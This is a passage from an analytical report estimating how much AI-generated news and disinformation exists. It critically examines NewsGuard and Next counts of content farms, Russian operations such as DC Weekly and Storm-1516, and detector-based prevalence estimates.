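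NewsGuard cannot have been adding 300 sites a month for long before March 2026, because a full year at that rate would have added 3,600, more than the whole list. Between mid-March and mid-July the list grew by 743, or about 186 a month. This apparent slowdown may be due to the July article using an older figure. If that figure dated from mid-May, the rate would be about 370 a month.

NewsGuard's March announcement gives three criteria for an AI content farm:

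- Pangram's detector indicates that AI produced a substantial portion of the content.
- The site does not clearly disclose this.
- An average reader would assume from the presentation that people wrote the articles.

Pangram's software picks out candidates, and NewsGuard's analysts then review them to remove false positives.

*Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, the tracker page that Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues updated five days later, has a fourth criterion, requiring strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight, such as chatbot error messages in numerous articles. Both pages give the total as 3,006, so it is unclear which definition the analysts applied. A local newspaper that uses AI for much of its copy without disclosing it could meet the first three criteria, but the fourth would exclude it if editors checked the articles. Neither definition requires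 any of the articles to be false.

Analysts could also reasonably disagree about whether a site clearly discloses its use of AI. *« Sites d'actu » générés par IA*, by the French media-criticism association Acrimed, describes a local news site for the town of Digne-les-Bains whose legal notice states that a computer program writes the articles, that nobody checks them before publication and that they may contain errors. Few readers open a legal notice, so this may not count as clear disclosure.

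### Why the count is not a growth curve

NewsGuard's count of AI content farms could have risen a good deal because analysts found more of the sites that already existed. Suppose that 10,000 such sites exist throughout a three-year period, and that analysts know of 5% of them at the start and 30% at the end. The count would rise from 500 to 3,000 even though nobody had launched a new site.

NewsGuard's search method changed during the period. Searching for chatbot phrases finds only sites whose publishers carelessly left them in. Pangram's detector also examines the rest of the text, so a site that opened in 2023 may not have been listed until 2026. NewsGuard announced the rate of 300 to 500 additions a month when it launched the new system, and some of these were probably older sites that the earlier method had missed.

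NewsGuard also loosened its definition. It originally called these sites "Unreliable AI-Generated News" sites and defined them as mostly or entirely AI-generated, with little or no human oversight. It now calls them AI content farms and requires only a "substantial portion" of AI content, which brings in existing sites that the earlier definition excluded.

How widely NewsGuard searches also limits its count. Battelle Media's *Come With Me on a Spin Through the Hellscape* (2023) expressed surprise that NewsGuard had found only about 250 sites and guessed that the number was in the tens of thousands. NewsGuard's list covered the same 16 languages when it had 794 sites and when it had 3,749. Hindi, Japanese and Polish are not among them. Publishers in those languages have presumably used AI too, so the 16 languages probably reflect where NewsGuard looks.

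The total may include closed sites, since NewsGuard did not say in its announcement whether it removes them. If it never removes them, the total is the number of sites ever found and can only rise. According to *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025), owners also often move to new web addresses after being exposed, so one business could appear on the list several times.

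No comparable count exists from before ChatGPT. Steven Brill, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, compared the new sites in 2023 with the Macedonian content farms that had spread misinformation a few years earlier. NewsGuard's list can grow even if the number of content farms does not, because an old content farm joins the list when it replaces its writers with a language model.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in a high total. It sells the list to advertisers, who use it to keep their ads off the sites, and a list that grows quickly is easier to sell. But listing legitimate publishers by mistake would make the product worse. Outsiders cannot easily check for such mistakes because NewsGuard gives the full list only to those who request access.

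### The French sites and their operators

Next has found far more sites in French than NewsGuard has in all 16 languages. Its investigation began in early 2024, when Google Alerts, an email service that reports new search results, started sending the journalist Jean-Marc Manach links to news sites he had never heard of. He discovered that their journalists did not exist. He had identified about 75 sites by May 2024 and about 1,000 by early 2025. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), an article Next wrote jointly with the association Wikimédia France, puts the total at nearly 20,000 in November 2026.

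To identify AI-written sites, Manach checks how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, and whether the author appears to be a real person. He does not use AI detectors, which he considers too error-prone. He also looks up the publisher named in the legal notice, the other web addresses the owner has registered, and any sites that share the same advertising account. Identifying one site can therefore reveal a whole network, which helps explain how the count grew so fast. Readers have also sent more than 5,000 reports through Next's browser extension.

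The best evidence of the list's accuracy comes from Wikipedia volunteers, who checked just over 800 of the sites, all cited in French Wikipedia, and found no false positives. If they checked every site correctly, the error rate among such sites is probably below 0.4%. But they were deciding whether each site was an acceptable source, and a bad site written by people could also fail that test. Cited sites may also differ from the thousands that nobody reads.

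Next's definition is not entirely consistent either. In a passage that Acrimed quotes, Next counts sites whose articles are largely AI-generated and published with little or no checking. It excludes those that use AI only for tasks such as headlines, summaries and translations. But *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) uses a much broader category, describing the 8,900 sites known at that point as "wholly or partly" AI-generated.

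The number of operators is far smaller than the number of sites.

| Date | Sites found | Operators identified |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | More than 4,000 | 120 |
| December 2025 | 8,900 | More than 200 |
| July 2026 | More than 15,000 | Fewer than 300, behind more than 75% of the sites |

On the July 2026 figures, these operators run an average of at least about 38 sites each, but the distribution is very uneven. Manach told Jordaan that about 100 operators manage more than 20 sites each, and that some have more than 100 or even 10,000. If all the sites in a network of 10,000 were on Next's list, one business would account for up to two-thirds of the French total. A single person could then raise the count noticeably by registering another thousand addresses.

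The operator count is therefore better than the site count for judging whether cheap text attracted new publishers. It suggests a few hundred businesses, not many thousands, but is probably an underestimate because owners can be hard to identify when their sites are hosted outside France. Most of the known operators are specialists in search engine optimisation (SEO), which means getting pages to rank highly in search results. They are often one-person companies that are new to publishing news.

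Very few of the sites attract a large audience. Only 251 of the 8,900 had ever been among the 1,000 sites promoted most by Google Discover, Google's recommendation feed. The audience-measurement company Médiamétrie had data on 231 of those. Its panel of 20,000 people visited 186 of them between January and October 2025, and 87% of the visited sites had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month. Yet the largest publisher reached 7.3 million people a month across its sites. Most newcomers find few readers, as the demand-limit argument predicts, but the argument does not explain how one gained an audience that large.

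The audience has grown more slowly than the number of sites. Journal du Net's *Près de 4 français sur 10 consultent des sites d'information générés* (2026) reports that 232 leading sites together had 21.9 million monthly visitors in April 2025 and 23 million a year later, an increase of 5%, while the number of sites known to Next multiplied. Monthly figures count a daily reader the same as someone who visits once, so the amount of reading could have risen more.

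France may be an unusual case. In 2023 and 2024, early operators sold YouTube tutorials on how to exploit Discover with AI, and some now consider the French market overcrowded and are looking abroad. But Next has also searched hardest for French-language sites. Manach has found about 1,500 sites in English, more than 200 in German and 130 in Spanish, and a team that specialised in one of those languages might find many more.

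Comparing Next's list with NewsGuard's would give a better estimate of the total. Suppose NewsGuard had 500 French-language sites and 300 of them were among Next's 15,000. Next would have found 60% of NewsGuard's sites, and if it had also found 60% of all French-language sites, there would be about 25,000. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate would be too low if both teams tend to find the same prominent sites, which seems likely. Neither organisation appears to have published the overlap.

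### From article to advertising income

Most of the French sites exist to make money, according to Manach. Their operators usually have a language model translate or reword other people's articles. Manach found translated articles from Politico and Euronews, and paraphrases meant to keep search engines from detecting the copying. The most prolific site copied more than 6,000 articles on some days, and more than 40 French media organisations took legal action against it. Operators may also publish several versions of one story, because each version is another chance to appear in a recommendation feed. Manach saw 500 articles published under one journalist's name in a single day.

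The operators then try to get the article into Google Discover, which appears in Google's app and on Android phones. Discover selects articles based on a person's earlier searches and activity, so readers don't have to look for the story. Krug and Manach report that Google was the last site people visited before an AI-generated one in 77% of cases. This fits the operators' strategy, but the figure includes ordinary Google searches and doesn't show whether the person clicked on a link.

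The operator earns money from ads that Google's AdSense service supplies to its site. Google does not pay it for appearing in Discover. In programmatic advertising of this kind, software buys and places the ads, usually without anyone at the advertiser choosing the site, so companies can fund content farms they have never heard of. NewsGuard found ads from 141 major brands on such sites within two months.

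Operators can also sell links. Search engines tend to rank a page higher when other sites link to it, so businesses pay for links from sites that look like news outlets. Operators can earn this money with hardly any readers, which explains why someone would run thousands of sites that almost nobody visits. Each site needs enough plausible text to look real, and language models produce it very cheaply.

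There is little evidence of how much these sites earn. Manach told Waugh that successful operators could hope to earn thousands a day from Discover and that at least two site owners had probably become millionaires. He later told Jordaan that two operators had made more than $2 million in three months from one English-language site. None of these claims comes with published financial accounts.

At the invented rate used earlier, $5 per thousand views, the claimed income of $2 million in three months would require 400 million page views, or about 4.4 million a day. That is about as many as all the French sites that Médiamétrie measured had between them in October 2025. It is more likely that the site earned well over $5 per thousand views, perhaps because it had American readers, than that it matched the whole group's traffic. The claim could also be exaggerated.

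At $5 per thousand views, the French sites would together make about $8 million a year, or an average of $43,000 for each of the 186 that the panel visited. Most would make far less, since a few sites have much of the audience. But a few thousand dollars a year from each site can be worthwhile for an operator who runs dozens and pays no writers.

### Brown Brothers Media

Some operators buy established news sites instead of creating new ones. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, an investigation for the online magazine Futurism, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) describe how Brown Brothers Media bought publications on subjects such as space, parenting and business and filled them with AI-generated articles. They counted many thousands of articles a month across the network, and also found plagiarism and invented writers.

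Former insiders told Futurism that the company fired a large proportion of its writers in 2024 as it adopted AI. It still used some human writers, since A.V. Club's *Read This* summary of the investigation refers to the exploitation of writers in Southeast Asia. AI text seems to have replaced some human work and increased the number of articles.

An established site has a name that readers recognise and, usually, years of links from other sites. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that most of Brown Brothers' traffic seemed to come from Google. Articles from its publications VegOut, Silicon Canals and Space Daily often appeared at the very top of the "For You" tab in Google News, and many were slight variations on the same story. The company published articles at Space Daily under the name of an invented NASA engineer, according to *A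 Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026).

Simon and Altay expect the fear of losing a reputation to restrain established newsrooms. That fear may matter less to a company that buys a struggling publication to earn what it can from the name and then move on.

Brown Brothers claimed in 2025 that its network had more than 50 million page views a month, a figure that outsiders cannot easily verify. At an invented rate of $5 per thousand views, that would bring in $250,000 a month. If the network published 10,000 articles a month, also an invented number, each would average 5,000 views and earn $25. A human-written article that cost $20 would leave a profit of $5, while an unreviewed AI-generated one would leave almost $25, about five times as much.

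The purchases added no new sites, and fixed labels like Hanley and Durumeric's would not reflect the change of owner. Futurism had to trace the ownership itself. *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives the results. The company deleted large amounts of content once the reporters began asking questions. By 30 September 2026 it had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, so any list that still includes its sites counts publications that are producing nothing new.

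An established publisher can also let a contractor publish under its name, so the boundary between content farms and the established press is less clear than it appears from the counts. In November 2026 Google removed nine AI-generated French sites from Discover, where they had accounted for about 2% of the articles shown in France. Four of the sites used the web addresses of the newspapers Ouest-France and 20 Minutes. A subcontractor ran those four, according to Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), an AI-written summary of Next's reporting, labelled as such.

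### How much of it is false

In October 2025, an AI content farm called News 24 published a story that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. NewsGuard found ads from Expedia, AT&T, YouTube and other well-known companies on the story. It is unclear whether a person invented the claim to attract clicks or a language model generated it.

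The site CitizenWatchReport falsely claimed that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, and then so did large social media accounts in the United States. In France, human journalists repeated an AI-generated story that cars more than ten years old would soon need an annual inspection. The sites can also mislead people who are checking facts. According to LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), French Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of the sites on Next's list, although many of the cited articles may be accurate.

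These cases show that AI content farms publish false stories, but not how often. NewsGuard describes their content as "often inaccurate" without giving a rate, and because it specialises in tracking false claims, it is more likely to notice a false article than a dull one. Much of the output may be accurate but low in quality. A reporter at 404 Media set up an automated site that published dozens of short technology articles, which were accurate as far as the reporter could tell. A model that rewords a real newspaper article will usually keep most of its facts, but may add errors.

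The newspaper audit found factual errors in 41% of the AI-generated articles it checked, but that rate may not apply to content farms. They probably check their articles less than newspapers do, which should increase errors, but they also copy more finished articles, which may reduce errors. Many of the errors in the audit were less serious than an invented government policy.

The share of articles that are false matters because the sites could publish a very large number. NewsGuard reports that they tend to publish dozens of articles a day. At 24 a day, the 3,749 sites on its list would publish about 90,000 articles a day, or 2.7 million a month. That is almost twice as many as Hanley and Durumeric collected from their 3,074 sites in May 2023, although their total covered only English and left out short articles. If 1% of the 90,000 were false, the sites would publish 900 false articles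 a day, or 9,000 if 10% were false. The true volume could be much lower if many of the sites are inactive, and some of it would replace articles that people used to write for content farms.

A useful estimate would require a random sample of articles from the full list, checked by people who did not know which site each article came from. It would also have to separate sites that set out to deceive from sites that sell links, which need only harmless filler. Of the 3,006 sites on NewsGuard's March list, 358 belong to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that sets out to deceive.

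## A Russian-backed news site before and after it adopted a language model

Most of the sites linked to Storm-1516 opened after the operation had started using language models, so they have no earlier output for comparison. An older site, DC Weekly, ran for more than two years before its operators adopted a language model. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared its articles from before and after the change. The researchers had a nearly complete record of the site's output and could date the change without relying on an AI-text detector.

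### DC Weekly and how it got its articles

DC Weekly presented itself as an American news outlet. Its operators used an off-the-shelf page template, invented the journalists and constantly added new articles. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, the research group behind the study, exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. By then the site had helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, links DC Weekly to newer sites in the Storm-1516 network, which it calls CopyCop.

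Before the site was publicly exposed, Wack and colleagues downloaded every post on it. The publishing software numbers posts automatically, and the sequence had few gaps, which suggests that little was missing. They analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

Researchers traced every article that DC Weekly published before 20 September 2023 to a small group of other sites, mainly the Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. The operators had copied the text word for word, at most replacing the source's name with DC Weekly's. From that day on, searches for phrases from the site's news stories found no match, but the stories still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as articles published the same day elsewhere, mostly by Fox News and Russian state media. One article from 20 September included a disclaimer that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

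Some later articles still contained notes about the instructions. According to one note, the article took a critical tone towards American support for Ukraine, and according to another, it favoured Republicans over Democrats. The operators also had the model score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose what to publish. A Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax authority scored 75.

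The change in wording and the leftover notes are much stronger evidence of AI use than a detector's score would be, but they are weaker evidence of which model the operators used, because a model's output about its own version is often wrong.

### More articles on more subjects

After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months earlier in 2023. Given the total of 22,889 articles, that implies roughly 65 to 80 a day in the busier months and 160 to 195 after the switch. These estimates are uncertain because output fell substantially in the two months just before the switch. Wack and colleagues left those months out of the main comparison because they would have exaggerated the increase.

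The subjects changed as well.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of topics within an article (entropy) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The entropy figures come from a topic model, a program that grouped words that tend to occur together into 28 topics and estimated each topic's share of each article. Entropy is zero for an article that belongs entirely to one topic and rises as the article spreads over more topics. If the study used natural logarithms, the averages correspond to about 1.3 and 1.6 equally weighted topics per article.

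Wack and colleagues interpret the increase as greater variety across the site, but they averaged the entropy of individual articles. A site with half its articles purely about football and half purely about war would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence of variety. The operators had relied on a few hyperpartisan sites, and the model let them translate Russian articles and add their preferred slant to mainstream American ones.

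The other four scores, for June and October 2023, measure a second program's confidence that an article fitted each description, not the share of articles that did. October included the Hamas attack on Israel and a mass shooting in Maine, so coverage of guns and crime would probably have risen anyway. The increase remained after Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, but those controls would not remove the effect of other violent news.

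### The survey experiment

To test whether the additional articles were less convincing, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. They showed them to American adults in a sample balanced by age, gender and political affiliation, and analysed 880 responses. Each participant read material from only one of the periods, then rated agreement with the article's main claim and the credibility of the website, both on five-point scales. The agreement question largely followed Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*

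Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513), and the implied 95% confidence interval excludes any change larger than about 0.05. With only ten articles per period, a different selection could have given a different result.

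The copied articles were also professional work, written by people at RT and the Gateway Pundit for their own readers. The survey therefore shows that a model could rewrite partisan news without making it noticeably less convincing. It provides little evidence about the site's invented stories, because a random choice of ten articles would probably include none of them. It also didn't measure how many people would have come across the articles, because participants were paid to read them.

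### Routine news as cover for planted stories

Wack and colleagues conclude that AI helped the site produce more disinformation, but they counted all its articles, most of which were rewritten or copied news. These articles probably served as cover, because an invented story about Zelensky's yachts looks more believable on a site with hundreds of ordinary reports. Other people can then cite the site without mentioning, or knowing, who made the story up, a process researchers call narrative laundering.

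Even if a dozen planted stories had all appeared during the eight months studied, they would make up about one in 1,900 articles. The operators could double the number of routine reports without inventing more stories, and the study doesn't report whether the number of planted stories changed. Once a site looks like a working news outlet, further routine articles probably add little to its credibility.

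The routine articles could mislead even when every fact was correct, because the operators told the model to slant them. But the copied articles were slanted too, and the move from the Gateway Pundit to Fox News as a main source could even have reduced the share of false articles. Determining whether DC Weekly published more misinformation after the switch, rather than just more text, would require fact-checking articles from both periods.

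### Whether the model caused the increase

The evidence that output rose is strong, but the study covers one site and has no control group. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other changes inside the operation. Congress was debating aid to Ukraine that autumn, which gave the operators a reason to expand DC Weekly. If they set up the AI system as part of that expansion, the decision to expand led them to adopt AI and also caused at least some of the additional articles. Without AI, they might have expanded by copying from more sites or hiring more people.

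Output may have fallen before the switch because the operators were busy preparing the new system. In that case the fall was a temporary effect of adopting it, and the earlier, busier months are the right baseline. Another possibility is that the operators had neglected the site and then received new money or staff, so the model may explain only part of the later increase. The fall also makes the study's regression discontinuity analysis harder to interpret. This analysis estimates the jump at the date of adoption from the trends on either side, and it found a significant increase. But the weeks just before adoption were unusually quiet, so some of the jump could be a return to normal.

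A busier news cycle is a less likely explanation. The Hamas attack came 17 days after the switch, so it could have raised output in October and November but could not explain a jump in September. Counting the articles that Fox News, RT and the Gateway Pundit published in the same weeks would help test this. Similar sites that kept copying articles by hand would make a better control group, if researchers could find them.

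The savings in Musser's cost model do not explain the increase well either, because they come from replacing paid writers, and DC Weekly had been copying its articles for almost nothing. The supply of suitable articles may have limited output. While the operators were copying, they depended on sites that already shared their slant, and those sites published a limited number of articles a day. The language model let them use almost any news story. That would explain why output and the range of sources grew together, though automating the selection and posting of articles could also have increased output.

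In an interview for *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025), Wack said that the results do not apply to campaigns in other contexts, but suspected that they understate AI's impact. They could equally overstate it for an operation that writes original articles and checks them carefully.

### From one site to several hundred

After the exposure, the operators quickly opened more sites like DC Weekly. Recorded Future (2024) found 120 that they had registered in three days that May, ahead of the American elections. The network had more than 1,000 author profiles. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted more than 300 new sites in 2025 up to September, including 94 aimed at Germany's election and 141 that posed as French media outlets. According to the report, an American living in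 Moscow very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence. Recorded Future also found evidence that the network now uses open models on its own servers, which Musser expected propagandists to do once monitoring by AI companies became costly enough.

NewsGuard separately found 139 fake French local news sites created between February and August 2025. Most of these sites are probably among Recorded Future's 141, so the two counts support each other but should not be added together.

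By March 2026, NewsGuard had linked 358 AI content farms to Storm-1516, while Recorded Future's two reports imply at least 420 sites. NewsGuard's count may be lower because some sites had closed or did not meet its criteria. One operation repeated the same method across these sites, so they do not represent hundreds of separate decisions to adopt AI. They suggest that easily produced text affected the number of sites more than the output of each site. An operator who can fill a new site with plausible news in a day also loses less when researchers expose an old one.

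Recorded Future examined 35 of the American sites and found that only six had carried the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 had only republished rewritten news. The company thinks operators usually leave such sites in this state until they need them.

There have been far fewer false stories than sites. In May 2025, the French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) attributed 77 campaigns since 2023 to Storm-1516. In the report it accompanied, the French agency VIGINUM counted more than 290 sites, or almost four for each campaign. NewsGuard (2026) counted 34 false claims aimed at France and Germany between January 2025 and late February 2026, compared with 12 in 2024. The 34 claims appeared in 175,000 posts and articles and had 274 million views on X alone, an average of about 8 million each.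 The number of people who saw them may be lower, because one person can view several posts and some views may have come from automated accounts.

NewsGuard links the growing focus on the two countries to Europe's larger role in supporting Ukraine, so the increase from 12 claims to 34 is not good evidence that AI produced more false stories. Politics also seems to determine when the stories appear. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* describes five that went viral between December 2024 and March 2025, each launched after President Emmanuel Macron expressed support for Ukraine or European rearmament. NewsGuard reports that five stories from those months drew 55.8 million views before it had found any network of fake local news sites in France. The operation could therefore reach a large audience through social media without such a network.

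The network may be using language models more in its planted stories. Recorded Future judged in 2024 that people had probably written those stories, and that the AI-generated articles were getting little or no attention on social media. But in June 2025, one of the network's American sites published an "exclusive" about a coming Russian attack on Ukraine with a language model's notes still at the end. According to the notes, the text was a rewrite, so a person may have written the original.

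The Pravda network, another Russian operation, publishes large volumes of text without writing it. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the network as 150 sites that republish state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It launched in April 2022, before ChatGPT. NewsGuard found that it had spread at least 207 false claims, some of which chatbots later repeated. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports on a Moscow agency's leaked plans for reference sites, news outlets and think tanks meant to influence search engines and chatbots. A site meant to influence software could be useful to its operators even if no person reads it. The documents don't show whether the plans worked.

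### Fake reports under real news brands

Russian operations have also made false stories more believable by presenting them as the work of real news organisations. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) summarises findings from NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, which counted at least 906 fake reports from March 2023 to September 2026 that used the names of 163 outlets in 21 countries. NewsGuard attributed the reports to three campaigns, including Storm-1516. Euronews was the most common target, with 82 fake reports.

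That is about 22 fake reports a month. DC Weekly would have published 906 articles in less than a week at its rate after the switch. But all 906 reports were fakes, while most of DC Weekly's articles were rewritten news. Operators who borrow a name readers already trust do not need hundreds of routine articles to make one story believable.

In March 2026, a fake Euronews website claimed that the Hungarian opposition leader Péter Magyar had called Donald Trump a "senile grandpa". Euronews (2026) reports that the article carried a real person's byline. In July, a fake edition of a Euronews programme used an AI-generated voice to accuse Zelensky's parents of receiving $11 million, and drew millions of views. AI was useful there because it could imitate a broadcast, while the script was short enough for a person to write in a few minutes.

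Storm-1516 also combines the two methods. The Record's *Russia-linked group spoofing European journalists to spread disinformation* reports that the operation put real reporters' names and photographs on articles at invented outlets. One outlet, Courrier France 24, accused a French nuclear company of shipping radioactive waste to Armenia. The company and Armenian officials denied it.

NewsGuard counted 44 fake reports under real news brands in the first six months of 2025 and 421 in the same period of 2026. It first reported an 850% rise, then added a note that this may have overstated the increase because its 2025 searches had been less rigorous. Some of the rise may be real, since Hungary held an election in April 2026 and France will choose a president in April 2027. Observador's *Fakenews. Aumentam reportagens falsas nos media europeus atribuídas à Rússia* (2026) reports that Russian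 campaigns intensify before elections and that 85 of the fake reports concerned the French one. The elections would be a reason for more fakes in 2026 even if the cost of producing them had not changed.

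## AI-written text in collections of fact-checked falsehoods

Researchers can start with fact-checked claims, rather than with publishers, and estimate how often a language model wrote the text. *Beyond speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) does this with MultiClaim, a multilingual collection of social media posts that match fact-checked claims. The share of posts flagged as AI-generated rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023.

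MultiClaim has about 25,000 posts for each of those years. The fact-checkers' verdict on over 90% of the whole collection was "false", "misleading" or uncategorised. Macko and colleagues ran two detectors on the posts, both adapted from Google's open model Gemma 2. They trained one on text from a wide mix of sources and the other on news articles and social media posts. They flagged a post only if one detector put the probability that it was AI-written at 1.0 and the other put it above zero.

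### Why "at least 1.7%" does not follow

Macko and colleagues write that they are highly confident that language models generated or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 texts. They multiplied the share of texts flagged, 1.85%, by a precision (share of correct flags) of 93%, the lowest in their tests on five collections of labelled text. The 1.7% figure is a minimum if at least 93% of the flags were correct, since any AI-generated texts that the detectors missed would add to it.

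Precision falls as AI text becomes rarer, but between 50% and 89% of the texts in the five test collections were AI-generated.

MultiSocial, the test collection most like MultiClaim, contains real social media posts and paraphrases of them by language models. On MultiSocial, the combined detectors had a false positive rate of 1.08% and a sensitivity of 49.9%. The table shows the precision that results from these rates as AI text becomes rarer.

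| AI-generated share of the collection | Precision |
|---|---|
| 87% (MultiSocial itself) | 99.7% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 1.6% | 43% |
| 0.5% | 19% |

The standard correction for these error rates lowers the 1.85% flagged in 2023 to an estimated prevalence of about 1.6%, or about 394 AI-generated posts in a year with 25,000 posts. The detectors would flag half of these, 197, along with 266 human-written posts, so fewer than half of the flags would be correct.

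The corrected figure of 1.6% is close to the paper's 1.7% only because two errors nearly cancel. The paper's calculation counts too many false positives as AI text and leaves out the AI-generated posts that the detectors missed. For 2021, the same correction gives −0.3% because the flagged share that year was below the false positive rate.

### The rise from 2021 to 2023

The evidence is stronger for the increase than for the level. The next table repeats the correction with the error rates from each of the five test collections.

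| Test collection | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Prevalence, 2021 | Prevalence, 2023 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSocial (social media posts) | 1.08% | 49.9% | −0.3% | 1.6% | 1.9 |
| MULTITuDE (news) | 0.93% | 74.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3 |
| GenAI (mixed sources) | 0.25% | 51.9% | 1.3% | 3.1% | 1.8 |
| SemEval (student essays and news) | 5.79% | 98.5% | −5.2% | −4.2% | 1.0 |
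| MIX (mixed sources) | 4.76% | 69.2% | −5.9% | −4.5% | 1.4 |

The estimates for 2023 range from −4.5%, which is impossible, to 3.1%, while the estimated rise ranges only from 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points. The two collections with the highest false positive rates are the two that neither detector was trained on, which suggests that the detectors make more mistakes on unfamiliar material. However, rates that high cannot apply to MultiClaim, where the detectors flagged only 0.93% of the 2021 posts.

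That limit supports a better argument about the share of posts AI wrote. The false positive rate in 2021 cannot have been much above 0.93%. If it was the same in 2023, at least half of that year's flags were correct, and AI wrote at least 0.9% of the posts even if the detectors missed no AI-written posts. If they missed half, as they did on MultiSocial, the true share was between 1.9% and 3.7%. The claim that AI wrote at least 1.7% may well be true, but supporting it requires the comparison with 2021 and an assumption about the detectors' sensitivity.

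The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since flagged posts doubled from about 230 to about 460. But people copy and paste posts, so one widely shared AI-generated text could account for several flags. The mix of languages may also have changed. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the detectors always flagged 4.5% of Polish and French posts and 0.7% of all others. Polish and French posts would have had to grow from 6% to 30% of the collection to produce the whole increase, so a smaller shift could explain only part of it.

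The paper also gives a second, much less reliable estimate. Between 2021 and 2023, the average probability of AI authorship rose from 0.04 to 0.05 for the detector trained on news and posts, and from 0.27 to 0.36 for the one trained on mixed sources. From this, Macko and colleagues estimate that AI wrote at least 1.5% to 15% of the 2023 texts. But few people used language models in 2021, so an average of 0.27 that year means the second detector was giving substantial scores to human writing. A small change in how people write could raise thousands of these scores slightly and shift the average as much as a few hundred AI-generated posts would.

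A later collection of posts on X about the 2024 American election is consistent with the main result. In monthly samples of up to 10,000 posts, the share flagged as AI-written rose from 0.44% in January to 2.39% in November. The posts were about politics in general and fact-checkers had not judged them, so the rise is evidence that people used language models more, but it doesn't show whether the posts were false.

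### Differences between languages and platforms

In MultiClaim, the detectors flagged 4.7% of the Polish posts and 4.2% of the French ones, far more than the average. In a collection of Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, they flagged more than 10% of the French texts, about 4.7% of the English ones and less than 0.5% of those in Hebrew, Hindi and Arabic. Macko and colleagues see this as a reason to focus countermeasures on the languages with the highest shares.

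Different error rates across languages could produce the same pattern. The detector trained on mixed sources had a false positive rate above 10% in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, so Macko and colleagues disregarded its confident flags in those languages. This sensibly reduces false alarms but also makes AI text harder to find, which may partly explain the low Arabic share. The false positive rates for Polish and French were below 10%, but even a rate of 4% would account for almost all the flags in either language. The high French share in both collections doesn't rule out detector error, because the same two detectors produced both results. Comparing French posts from 2021 with those from 2023 would be more informative.

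The detectors flagged 0.64% of posts from Twitter, 1.29% from Facebook and 1.5% from Instagram as AI-written. Tweets are usually shorter, and AI text is harder to detect in short posts, so the lower figure for Twitter may not mean that fewer people there used AI.

### Is false text more likely to be AI-generated?

Macko and colleagues also examined a collection of English-language news articles about American elections, published between April and October 2023. GPT-4 had labelled each article as real or fake, and people had reviewed the labels. The detectors flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones.

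The gap of 0.66 percentage points is in the same direction as the one Hanley and Durumeric found between unreliable and mainstream sites, but it is so small that distinguishing it from chance would take roughly 5,000 articles of each kind. If an article's style affected GPT-4's judgment of whether it was fake, that could also have created a link between falsehood and AI-like writing that the reviewers did not notice.

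MultiClaim offers only a weak comparison between false and true posts. The detectors flagged 1.36% of the posts rated "false" and 0.76% of those rated "true". Only 786 posts were rated true, so the detectors flagged about six of them, compared with about eleven if the rate had been 1.36%. Macko and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show significantly more use of language models for disinformation than for legitimate purposes.

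A flag is also weak evidence of who invented the claim. If someone who believes a false story asks ChatGPT to translate or tidy up a post about it, detectors may flag the post, although the falsehood would have circulated anyway. The important cases for judging whether easily generated text increased the supply of false news are posts that nobody would have written without a model, and a detector cannot identify them.

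### How fact-checkers' choices shape the collections

Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that are spreading widely or look suspicious. Choosing widely shared claims leaves out the routine articles on sites like DC Weekly and most of what AI content farms publish, because hardly anyone shares them. Even a large number of false articles would therefore barely show up in MultiClaim if nobody read them.

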